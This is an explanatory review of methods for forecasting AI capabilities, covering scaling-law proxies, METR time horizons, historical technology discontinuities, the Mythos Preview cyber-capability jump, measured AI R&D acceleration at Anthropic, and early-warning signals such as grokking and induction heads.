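Other measures of a model's predictions may be a better guide to its scores than average loss. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model an expert's written solution to a problem and measure how well it predicts each token. A model that can't solve a problem alone may still predict much of the expert's solution, and a model that does this well is probably closer to solving the problem. The measures include how often the expert's token is among the model's top five guesses and how spread out the guesses are. The researchers combine ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 proxy metrics.

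To test these as forecasts, they fitted curves to saved versions of a single 7-billion-parameter model from roughly the first eighteenth of its training, then predicted its final scores on ten multiple-choice tests. The proxy's typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computing power. But the proxy was the most accurate predictor on only five of the ten tests. On OpenBookQA, a science test, it missed by 6.9 points, while the forecast from computing power was almost exactly right. Its advantage is that it never missed by as much as the other two methods, which were each off by about 13 points on one test.

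This experiment shows that performance late in training can be predicted from performance early in training, for one run of one model on fairly easy questions. It does not show that the performance of large models can be predicted from small ones. In another experiment, Patel and colleagues used harder problems, such as olympiad mathematics, but only to rank existing models. Across 18 models, their best method had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.36 for loss on general text. Such a ranking is useful to a developer choosing between models, but not to a planner who wants to know whether the next model will pass some level of ability, because a ranking doesn't measure that level.

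### The best score a budget can buy

The forecasts so far concern models that have just finished their main training run. But developers train models further before release, and other people may train them further still. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore ask how high a model can score, given the computing power of its main run, after whatever further training people currently know how to do.

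They gathered the results of about 7,000 models on six benchmarks and drew a ceiling for each benchmark:

q(C) = y₀ + h/(1 + e^(−(a + β log₁₀ C)))

The curve again has an S shape, with y₀ as its floor and h as its height, but it rises with computing power C instead of falling with loss. In the fit, a model above the curve counts 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below, so only about one model in 50 scores above it. For a main training run of 10^24 operations, the curve puts the ceiling at 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 54% on the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

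To test whether such ceilings last, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next, usually three months later. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the ceiling stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. A share of 96% would mean that 4% of models beat the ceiling, twice as many as intended. The check covered only amounts of computing power that earlier models had used, so it didn't test whether the ceilings hold for larger amounts. Most of a further 2,400 models, some released as late as March 2026, also stayed below the ceilings.

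The clear exception was mathematics, where the ceiling kept rising. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach 3% on the hard competition problems at the start of the period and 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge than the competition problems do, the best models of that size went from 15% to 52%. (These figures hold the number of parameters fixed, not the computing power, and some of the later models may simply have read more text.)

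Comparing models before and after further training suggests why mathematics is different. On MMLU-Pro, models already score close to the ceiling before further training. On mathematics and on following instructions they score far below it, so much of their final performance comes from the further training. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, find a similar pattern with other methods. In their results, a model's knowledge depends mainly on its size, but models trained to write out a chain of thought are much better at quantitative and logical reasoning, even some with only 7 billion parameters.

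Computing power is therefore a less reliable guide to a model's abilities than it was when those abilities came mostly from the main training run. A law that applied only to models above a certain threshold of training computation could miss a model below it that had become very good at reasoning through later training. Dangers that depend mostly on knowledge should be easier to foresee from computing power than those that depend on reasoning, although many will depend on both. These ceilings also don't account for the extra computing power a model may use while it answers.

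Right after their main training run, models trained with more computing power often score lower than models trained with less. The best scores reached after further training rise much more steadily with computing power. Computing power is therefore a better guide to what people can eventually get a model to do than to what it can do when its main run ends. This helps planners, because a model's best achievable performance is usually what matters for safety. But the best scores so far reflect only the training methods people have tried. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new kind of training could raise them without any increase in computing power, as seems to have happened in mathematics. Forecasters who plot ability against calendar dates avoid this problem because their trend combines all sources of improvement.

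### Predicting which tasks a model will manage

Once a model exists, people want to know whether it can do a particular task. An average test score doesn't help much. If a model gets 80% on a mathematics test, the best guess from that score alone is that it has an 80% chance of answering any given question on the test correctly, whether the question is easy or hard.

Zhou and colleagues instead rate each task by what it demands. They wrote 18 scales, mostly for kinds of reasoning or areas of knowledge, with levels from 0 to "5 or more". They then had GPT-4o, a language model, use the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people who rated a sample. Next, they ran 15 models on the questions and worked out each model's ability on every scale, defined as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

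One 14-billion-parameter model had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, demands levels of 2 and 1 respectively, and the model got 90.5% of that benchmark right. Questions in the hard half of an olympiad benchmark demand around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model got 13.3% of those right. Both benchmarks are meant to test mathematical reasoning, which is why one research team can report that a model reasons well and another that it can't reason at all.

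The researchers trained a simple statistical program to predict from a question's ratings whether a given model would answer it correctly. For a random pair of questions, one the model got right and one it got wrong, the program gave a higher probability to the one it got right 84% of the time on familiar kinds of task, 81% on tasks the program had not seen and 75% on entire benchmarks it had not seen. Guessing would give 50%, as would using the model's average score as the prediction for every question. The program's probabilities were also well calibrated. On the unseen benchmarks, they differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average.

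The result on unseen benchmarks matters for harms that have never happened, because they offer no past cases of the kind used in the GPT-3 experiment. A program that makes predictions from a task's demands can learn from harmless tasks and then assess an unfamiliar one. In principle, someone could rate the demands of a dangerous task and estimate a model's chance of completing it without having the model attempt it.

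Nobody has shown that this method works for dangerous tasks. The benchmarks contain very few good questions at level 5 or above, where many dangerous tasks would probably belong. The experiments covered written questions, not agents that act over many steps, and none of the 15 models dates from 2026. The method also requires running a finished model on the questions, so it can't be used to predict what the next model will be able to do. Even on unseen benchmarks with ordinary questions, the program ranked about one pair in four in the wrong order.

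## Trends over time, and how often progress jumps ahead of them

A forecaster can also plot the abilities of past models against their release dates and extend the trend line, without considering computing power or training methods. The line keeps its slope as long as the combined effect of all the causes of progress stays steady, so she doesn't need to know what each one contributes. But her forecast will be wrong if a model lands far above the line or if progress speeds up, and both may have happened in 2026.

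### How long a task AI can complete

Most benchmarks don't last long enough to show a trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon get nearly everything right on a test, researchers write a harder one, and nobody can compare scores between the two. Trends on one test are also little help in predicting results on another. In 2013 someone might have forecast the speech recognition scores of 2015, but not that reading comprehension scores would rise sharply after 2016.

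METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, got round this by measuring tasks in human working time. Its researchers gathered tasks, mostly in software, that take people anything from a second to eight hours or more. They timed skilled people on them and had models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

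P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 60 minutes and k is 0.6, the model completes 80% of six-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that anyone can rely on the model for an hour's work. (Nor does it mean that the model works for an hour, since it may finish in minutes.)

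*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). This growth is roughly exponential, so forecasters describe it by its doubling time.

Suppose someone in February 2025 had wanted to know when a model would reach a time horizon of 16 hours. The best model then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 60 minutes, so reaching 16 hours would take four doublings. METR has estimated a doubling time of 207 days over the longer run and 89 days since 2024. Four doublings take 828 days at the slower rate, which gives June 2027, and 356 days at the faster rate, which gives mid-February 2026. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of "at least 16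 hours".

The faster rate was therefore about right, and the slower one was off by more than a year. But nobody had the faster rate in February 2025. METR calculated it almost a year later, in January 2026, and its published estimate of the doubling time in spring 2025 was about seven months. The forecaster could have extended the trend correctly only if she had known that the recent points mattered more than the older ones.

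Anyone forecasting now faces the same choice. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. A 16-hour horizon would reach 1,600 hours after two years at the faster rate, or 144 hours at the slower rate. The post forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027 because developers won't be able to keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning so quickly. This is further training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and spending on it can grow much faster than the overall budget only while it takes up a small part of that budget.

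The individual measurements are also very uncertain. Lee reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings, which is 11 months of progress if horizons double every 89 days and more than two years if they double every 207. To measure a horizon precisely, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and Claude Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest. METR could give only a lower bound for Mythos Preview, so we can't tell whether that model was on the trend or far above it. METR also revises its figures. Early in 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has since fallen from 14.5 hours to 12.

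In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace a large share of workers. A computer can score every task automatically, none involves dealing with other people's agents, and few penalise mistakes. He also objects that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample. This sampling problem may affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. If everyone METR timed took twice as long as a typical programmer, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The unrealistic tasks are a more serious problem, because nobody has shown that models improve as quickly at messy work as at tidy work.

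### How often technology has jumped

Any trend can break, and one way to judge the risk is to look at how often trends in other technologies have done so. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last updated substantially in 2020, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend implied. It measures the size in years:

discontinuity = (new record − last record) / progress per year − years since the last record

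Suppose the last record was 600 units, five years ago, and records had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine then reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. When progress is exponential, the same calculation uses doublings instead of units.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends across 21 case studies. In 20 of the trends, progress jumped at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend at least once, and in 15 it jumped a century or more, though much of the data was patchy. AI Impacts called jumps of more than 100 years large, and called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new point. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship Great Eastern, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic,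 the first non-stop flight across it, the George Washington Bridge, the German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor from 1987.

Some famous breakthroughs are missing from the list. Penicillin did not put deaths from syphilis in the United States ten years ahead of their trend. Neither of the two AI trends had a jump of ten years either. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and the other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. (The contest had only two earlier years of results, so there was hardly a trend to break.)

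AI Impacts picked 38 trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and 12 had a large and robust one. The group treats such figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The trends averaged 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which would mean about a 1% chance of one over a decade. But some of the trends cover thousands of years in which people hardly ever set a record. If we count by record instead, 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind, which would mean about a 50% chance of at least one over 50 new records. AI developers set records far more often than pyramid builders did, so the odds for AI depend heavily on which method we use, and the historical data don't show which is more appropriate.

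The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It came some 400 years early if we assume that ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that gets steeper until it is vertical, and the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

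### Which jumps people could have foreseen

A jump in one trend can sometimes be predicted from another trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the intercontinental missile as an example. Until 1957, the fastest way to get a bomb across the Atlantic was by plane. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of around 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. Rocket speeds were also rising faster than plane speeds. Someone who followed rocket speeds could therefore have predicted that, once rockets had the range, the time to deliver a bomb would drop from hours to minutes in a single step.

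The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic made the record for crossing speed jump for a similar reason. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could do about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged in 1909. Planes kept getting faster, but they didn't affect the record until one could fly 1,600 miles without landing. Two British airmen did that in 1919, travelling about four times as fast as the best liner.

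This is the same pattern as in a network break-in where every step has to succeed. A forecaster who plotted only completed crossings would have seen no progress until the jump. To predict the jump, she would have had to track how far planes could fly.

Other jumps came with less notice. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were around 4,500 times as powerful. The clue to this jump came from physics, not from the history of explosives, and by the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. Leo Szilard's warning in 1939 came only six years before the first bombs.

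Superconductors carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists took the accepted theory to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin, but in 1986 researchers found a surprising new kind that worked at around that limit, and in 1987 a related one that worked above 90 kelvin. By AI Impacts' measure, the first was 26 years ahead of the trend and the second was 140 years ahead. Anyone who had recognised the importance of the first would have had about a year's warning of the bigger jump.

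Sometimes progress jumps because somebody decides to pay for it. The Paris gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record that AI Impacts knew of was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time, but that nobody thought it worth building until Germany wanted to frighten Parisians. A trend in past records can therefore fall well short of what people were already able to do.

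### How far ahead of the trend Mythos Preview was

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations instead of the public because of its ability to attack software. Sceptics suspected that this ability was exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tests this by combining the results of about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and drawing a straight line through the models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

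Those intervals overlap, and people who compared the two models early on had good reason to call them equal. Some had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others had used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Harder tests showed a difference between them. On one simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute built, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it.

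The jump was mainly in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a known vulnerability. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding vulnerabilities. At 21 notable organisations that had used the model to check their software, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use to this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with that much searching. In curl, a code library that people had already checked heavily with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

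Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* makes a similar estimate for general ability. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale, and converts the gain from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon. That would take the horizon from 12 hours to 87. At 89 days per doubling, this is about 255 days of progress, made in about 60 days, so by AI Impacts' formula the model was roughly six and a half months early. This is close to Epoch AI's figure for security. But the estimate assumes that the index and the time horizon keep rising together, and METR's tasks are too easy to test that assumption for models this capable.

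AI Impacts would not count either of these as a discontinuity, since both fall far short of ten years of progress at the old rate. That threshold is very high for AI. At a doubling time of 207 days, ten years contain nearly 18 doublings, so a ten-year jump from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon would have produced a model with a horizon of about 200,000 hours, or a century of full-time work by one person. Developers could take everyone by surprise many times with smaller jumps.

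The seven-month gap also matters because defenders schedule their work over months. Someone who extended Epoch AI's trend would have expected a model this capable of cyberattacks in about November 2026, but Anthropic had one in April. A company that planned to replace its most vulnerable software by October would have expected to finish about a month before such a model existed. Epoch AI expects that if such models became widely available, defenders would have to patch their software much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

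### A jump or a steeper trend

One model above the trend line can't show whether progress jumped once or sped up permanently. Suppose ability used to rise by one point a month. After a single jump worth 7 months, later models stay 7 months ahead of the old trend. If the rate doubles instead, models are also 7 months ahead after 7 months, but a year later they are 19 months ahead. Historical jumps often marked the start of faster progress. The record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year before the discoveries of the 1980s and by 5.7 a year after them. In 1956 a British plane set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of the trend, and the annual gain in the record then rose from 16 miles an hour to 129.

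With Mythos Preview, both explanations were plausible for several months. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Later models would settle the question, but Anthropic had not released them.

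METR got to see them. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026 its staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) finds that since October 2025 benchmark scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about two years' worth of progress in one. METR measured this on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The company's report on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the figure at 1.7, and METR's is higher because it included newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three of those finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

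These extra models support a steeper trend more than a single jump. But the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only statistical uncertainty, and METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The index mostly covers tasks a computer can check, so progress on vaguer work may have sped up less. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. However, the index has sometimes understated gains in practical usefulness, and some growth rates were still rising when METR looked.

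The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its speed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and believes that most of it now comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Infobae gives METR's estimate of that share as about 80%, which is again very uncertain. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists them and makes few contributions entirely on its own. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity differs from the whole company's.

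Readers can't check most of this. METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though the companies give it access and free use of their models. The published scores give some support to the claim that progress has roughly doubled, but the public has little evidence beyond METR's judgement that AI is the main reason.

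METR's judgement carries more weight because the result went against what its own team had expected. They had thought a large acceleration unlikely, since new ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi, who was not surprised by the result himself. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was speeding up the company's staff fourfold. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa inferred from the amount of code Anthropic was producing that its researchers were at least twice as productive, though others at METR disagreed (Kwa, 2026).

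Doubling overall progress would require a much bigger gain in labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why; Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If computing power and better software each used to supply half of all progress, and computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, because ½ + 3 × ½ = 2. Software improvements need both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model these count equally and output rises with the square root of each, so tripling output with the same experimental computing power takes nine times the labour.

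Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten times, since faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is close to the 12 times employees reported, but both numbers are shaky. Her estimate also assumes METR is right about the cause.

The acceleration shortens every deadline that someone preparing defences worked out from the old trend. An ability that she expected from Anthropic in 12 months would arrive in about 6, or in 4 to 9 months across METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. She would also have found out late, because the models that revealed the change were inside the company. METR concluded that even Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

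If better AI keeps speeding up the research that produces it, the trend will keep getting steeper, and deadlines based on a constant doubled rate will also be too late. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The history of Royal Navy ships shows the risk of extending such curves. In the 1850s, the hyperbolic trend in their size implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, but nobody built a ship larger than the Great Eastern for some forty years. METR looked for limits that would stop Anthropic's progress in a similar way and saw no evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

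## Early signs that an abrupt gain is coming

If every model so far scores zero on an ability, there is no trend to extrapolate, and these are the abilities that seem to appear without warning. But models can make progress while still scoring zero. A model may succeed too rarely for an ordinary test to detect, it may need only a little training on the task, or the parts of the network that will perform the task may already be forming. Researchers have looked for signs of all three.

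### Counting very rare successes

Small tests miss rare successes. If a model succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of including at least one success, and a test of 30,000 has a 95% chance.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, therefore had models answer each question over and over until an answer passed, up to 100,000 times. If a model needs K attempts to get r passes, its estimated success rate is r/K. Even very small models turned out to succeed now and then, and on several tasks the rate rose with size according to a simple formula:

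P(N) = e^(−c/N^α)

N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants the researchers fit to the small models. The formula follows from the scaling law for loss if the loss on every token of the right answer shrinks towards zero at the same rate.

Suppose one model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and a model twice its size succeeds once in 1,000. If P is the success rate, −ln P has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Each further doubling in size should again reduce −ln P by a quarter, so the next three models should succeed 0.6%, 2% and 5% of the time.

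Hu and colleagues fitted their curves on models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the results of one with 2.4 billion. On a set of programming problems, the forecast and the real success rate were both 5.99%. For a second series of models, trained on different text, the forecast was 4.40% and the real rate was 4.28%. The worst forecast, for a task about films described in emojis, was 19% too high. These are good results, but the 2.4-billion-parameter model took only about 2.6 times as much computing power as the largest model used for the fit.

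The formula failed on five of eight puzzles with deliberately unnatural patterns, where success rates grew faster and faster compared with its curve. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too little data to fit. Hu and colleagues prove that having several steps in a task should make growth slow down, because the hardest step becomes the bottleneck, so multi-step tasks don't explain the acceleration. They suggest that a model may contain two mechanisms for the same task, and that the one that improves faster eventually takes over, but they admit that they tested this only superficially. If they are right, a forecaster could fit a curve perfectly to the early successes and still be badly wrong, because a different mechanism would produce the later ones.

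Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) extended the range of these forecasts in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They used saved versions of eight models to predict how the one trained with the most computing power would do on school mathematics. The forecasts became reliable once the fit included models trained with about a hundredth of the target's computing power. The typical error was then about 10% of −ln P, where P is the success rate, so a true rate of 5% would typically be predicted as between 4% and 7%. Predicting whether the model would succeed at least once in 10,000 attempts required models trained with about a thirtieth of the target's computing power.

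Sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute, and the people who attack a model may make more attempts than its testers can. If a model solves a problem with probability p, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. But the average p over a set of problems isn't enough to predict how many of them the model will solve in k attempts each. If p is 1% for every problem, 100 attempts at each will solve about 63% of them. If the model always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest, the average p is also 1%, but 100 attempts at each will solve only 1%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates how p varies between problems, using most of the attempts on the hardest ones. With 10,000 attempts in total, this method predicted the results of 10,000 attempts per problem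 much more accurately than earlier methods did. It assumes that attempts are independent, so it would underestimate an attacker who learns from each failure.

### Training small models on the task

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found another way to learn from models that fail at a task. They fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on examples of that task. Fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher loss than other models do, so the ability appears in weaker models, and using more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones.

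The forecast runs this process in reverse. Snell and colleagues took saved versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on different numbers of examples, and noted the loss at which the ability appeared each time. They described the pattern with

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where E is that loss, D is the number of examples, and k, α and C are constants. Then they reduced D to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains. The result is an estimate of the loss at which a model will manage the task without any fine-tuning.

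The estimate was within 0.1 of the true value on all four benchmarks, with the true value determined from models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Models with about a quarter of the necessary computing power were enough to predict the ability on MMLU and GSM8K, but the other two benchmarks required models with about half. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded.

Meta's Llama 2 models, which have up to 70 billion parameters, solve almost none of the problems in a hard programming benchmark. Snell and colleagues predicted that Llama 2 would start to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but nobody has been able to check this. The difference in loss between 70 and 325 billion parameters was only 0.15, so an error of 0.1, which counted as a success in the earlier tests, would be large here.

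A fourfold increase in computing power may be only the difference between one model and the next. That could still give months of useful warning. But for a dangerous task, the tester would need a few hundred worked examples and would end up with a model that is better at the task.

### Learning that doesn't show yet

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) describe an extreme case of hidden progress. They trained a small transformer on half of the division table for arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers start again from zero after 96, like the hours on a clock. Within 1,000 training steps, the model got nearly all of these divisions right, but it did no better than guessing on the other half of the table, so it had only memorised the answers. It barely improved on that half until about step 100,000, and was nearly perfect by about step 1,000,000. This late switch from memorising to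 generalising is called grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside a network before an abrupt gain. Their network learned to add modulo 113. By studying its parameters, they found that it turns each number into an angle, adds the numbers by rotating around a circle, and reads off the answer. It does this at five frequencies. When they deleted those five, the network did no better than chance, and when they deleted the others, it improved slightly.

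They could then go back through the training run and check how well the network would have done using only those five frequencies. This measure improved steadily before the test score rose. The network first memorised the answers, then built the rotation method alongside them. Finally it lost the memorised answers, because the training procedure penalised large parameters. The test score jumped only in this last phase, when the rotation method was already in place.

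A precursor is a measurable change of this kind that comes before the ability shows in behaviour. Nanda and colleagues found theirs in hindsight, since they had to reverse-engineer the finished network to learn which frequencies to track. Arithmetic tables are also an unusually clean case. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on more realistic data, including handwritten digits and film reviews, but the effect was weaker and needed a slightly unusual set-up. Researchers have since proposed many early signs of grokking, and *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) cites several.

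### Circuits that continue a pattern

A better-known example in language models involves induction heads. A transformer contains many attention heads, each of which selects which earlier tokens to take information from. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a news report mentions "Marlow Bridge" and "Marlow" appears again later, the induction head finds what came after the first "Marlow" and makes "Bridge" more likely to come next.

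An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so that "Bridge" carries the information that it followed "Marlow". The induction head then searches for that record. A model with only one layer has no earlier layer for the previous-token head, so it never forms induction heads.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed abruptly and early, and at the same point the models became much better at using the beginning of a text to predict the rest. When the researchers changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. In small models, removing the heads eliminated much of the improvement. For large models, the evidence is only correlational.

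The timing depends partly on the settings of the training run. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the heads never formed in models that could see only 16 tokens or fewer at once. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that when an ability appears also depends heavily on the random parameters a model starts with. The ability appeared at the same time as the model learned where to direct its attention, and copying the learned attention patterns into an earlier version of the model could make the ability appear there too.

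### Forecasting one training run at a time

An induction head needs a previous-token head, so someone who sees a previous-token head forming could predict that an induction head will follow. Howe tests this prediction in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (preprint, July 2026), with dates, error margins and a count of false alarms.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their random choices, on an artificial language in which passages sometimes repeat. A model counted as having the ability to predict repeated text once it was clearly good at it, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the run. The early warning was triggered when a previous-token head in the first layer, which attends to the token just before the current one, reached a fixed strength.

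Models whose alarm came early also gained the ability early, with a rank correlation of 0.977 between the two times. The median lead time was 975 steps, or about 15% of the run up to that point. For comparison, Howe set an alarm on the training loss and chose the best possible threshold with hindsight. That alarm had the same rank correlation, but its median lead was 50 steps, and in at least one run it went off after the ability had arrived.

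Howe then made the alarm into a forecasting rule, which predicts that the abrupt gain will come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it on other runs. In the blind tests, Howe publicly committed to the rule before training the new models and scored it once.

| What was new in the test | Forecast | Ability arrived within the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random choices (not blind) | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 15 of 15 runs |
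| Wider model, less repetition (blind) | the same | 10 of 10 |
| A different artificial language (blind) | the same | 9 of 10 |
| A different learning rate (blind) | 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm | 5 of 5 |

Someone who ignored the alarm and predicted step 6,525 for each of the first 30 runs would have been wrong by at most 875 steps. The alarm reduced that maximum error to 150 steps, which is a real improvement, though the timing of the gain didn't vary much to begin with.

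The forecast changes in the last row because the first version didn't hold up when the learning rate changed. When Howe halved this rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, the gap between alarm and ability became 2.27 times as long, so the old interval would have missed. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the ability, whatever the settings, and nobody knows why. The new rule, based on this pattern, is less precise. An alarm at step 5,000 gives an interval from 5,550 to 6,800, about four times as wide as the old one. Five hits out of five is also weak evidence, since a rule that is right only 60% of the time would get five out of five about one time in 13.

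### Why lead time needs a count of false alarms

The lead time of an alarm means little unless we also know how often it goes off for nothing. An alarm that goes off at the first step of every training run gives the longest possible lead time and never misses a gain, but it is useless. A developer can avoid nearly all false alarms by waiting until the ability is obvious, but that leaves no lead time.

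Accuracy alone doesn't show how much warning an alarm gives. Howe had planned to compare the two alarms only by rank correlation, and they tied on that measure, although one gave 20 times as much warning as the other. Forecasters outside AI have faced the same problem. *EMBERS at 4 years* (2016) describes a system that predicts civil unrest in Latin America. Its developers measure how many days each alert precedes the news, and they also count the alerts that match no event and the events that had no alert.

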